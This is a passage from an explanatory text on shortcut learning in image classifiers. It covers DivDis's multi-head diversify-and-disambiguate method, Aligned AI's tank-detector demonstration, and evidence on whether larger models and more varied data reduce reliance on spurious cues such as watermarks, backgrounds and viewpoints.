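### Learning several rules and asking which one is meant

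When position and shape fit the training labels equally well, the labelled images don't show which one people mean. One response is to learn both rules and ask people to choose between them.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of Aligned AI described such a system on the Alignment Forum. To recreate an apocryphal story about a tank detector that had learned the weather, they fine-tuned a CLIP model on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests without tanks on dark days. The classifier separated the training images perfectly but failed on unlabelled images in which the weather varied. According to the company, its algorithm then found a second rule that also fitted the labels, and a person could see which rule was right from just two pictures on which the rules disagreed most. The post doesn't explain how the algorithm works and gives no accuracy figures, so it is more a company's account of its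 own product than a test of the idea. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), concerns the company's ACE algorithm in a computer game, not in image classification.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, published a method of this kind in full. Their network, DivDis, has one shared body and two or more final layers, called heads. It minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i)$$

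The first term makes every head fit the labelled images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled images, a measure of how much one prediction reveals about the other. The third keeps a head from predicting the same class for nearly every unlabelled image.

On unlabelled stars and moons scattered over the canvas, two heads that both used location would always agree, and their mutual information would be 0.69. It would also be 0.69 if one head always gave the opposite answer, because both would still use location. If one head used location and the other shape, they would agree half the time and their mutual information would be zero. A person then labels a few pictures on which the heads disagree, and the program keeps the head with more correct answers, so here a single star in the top left would be enough to choose between them.

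Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. When they used 16 labels to choose between its heads, DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst group. Choosing between two independently trained networks in the same way gave 36.0%, because both relied on the background. On images of digits stacked with vehicles, where the two matched perfectly in training, DivDis scored over 75%, while ordinary training, group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than guessing.

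The researchers also suggest choosing a head by its saliency map, which worked for digits and vehicles because they occupy different halves of the image. This method would work poorly for choosing between a head that uses location and one that uses shape, because both maps could highlight the same star. For geometric shortcuts, images on which the heads disagree are a safer basis for the choice.

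DivDis needs unlabelled images in which the features do not always occur together, such as images of kettles in many parts of the frame. These take less work to collect than labelled images, but someone still has to collect them. DivDis also may not find the intended rule. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that DivDis and a similar method learn rules that the learning algorithm is already biased towards. On the stars and moons, two heads might use location and the number of white pixels, and neither would use shape.

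### Larger models and more varied data

Larger models trained on more varied images may stop failing without any of these remedies. The evidence on viewpoint is encouraging. Gemini recognised rotated objects almost as well as people did, and the models that solved the most visual anagrams had trained on very large collections of images. More varied images also directly fill gaps in what the training data covers.

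Evidence on planted and natural shortcuts is more mixed. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. A large CLIP model lost only 4.4 points, but its accuracy on cartons was 12 percentage points higher when they had the watermark, so it used the cue too. Web collections like those used to train CLIP also contain watermarked cartons.

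Some large models relied less on one cue and more on another. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost 5.4 points of accuracy when a random background replaced one from the object's own class. SWAG, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, lost 10.4 points when the researchers trained only a new last layer and 4.4 when they fine-tuned the whole network. The increased reliance on background therefore came partly from how they adapted the model. Several of the other increases in the study were small.

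*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) looked for shortcuts behind the errors that large vision-language models made on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o proposed a spurious feature for each error, people checked the proposals, and an image generator produced pictures with and without the feature. This method can confirm that the shortcuts exist, but because it starts from errors, it does not show how common they are.

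Increasing model size alone did little to improve performance on the worst viewpoints. Ruan and colleagues tested 40 ImageNet-trained models on nearly 100,000 rendered views chosen to cause errors. Larger models did better within each family, but the best of the 40 scored 29.4%. The team's own ViT-B/16, a much smaller model trained on worst-case views, scored 75.5%. It had the advantage of training on similar renderings, and the comparison doesn't cover models trained on billions of images.

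More data removes a shortcut only if the new images break the correlation. Another billion ordinary photographs would probably preserve the link between an object's height in the picture and its distance. But even a small number of counterexamples can be effective, as Eulig and colleagues found with coloured digits.
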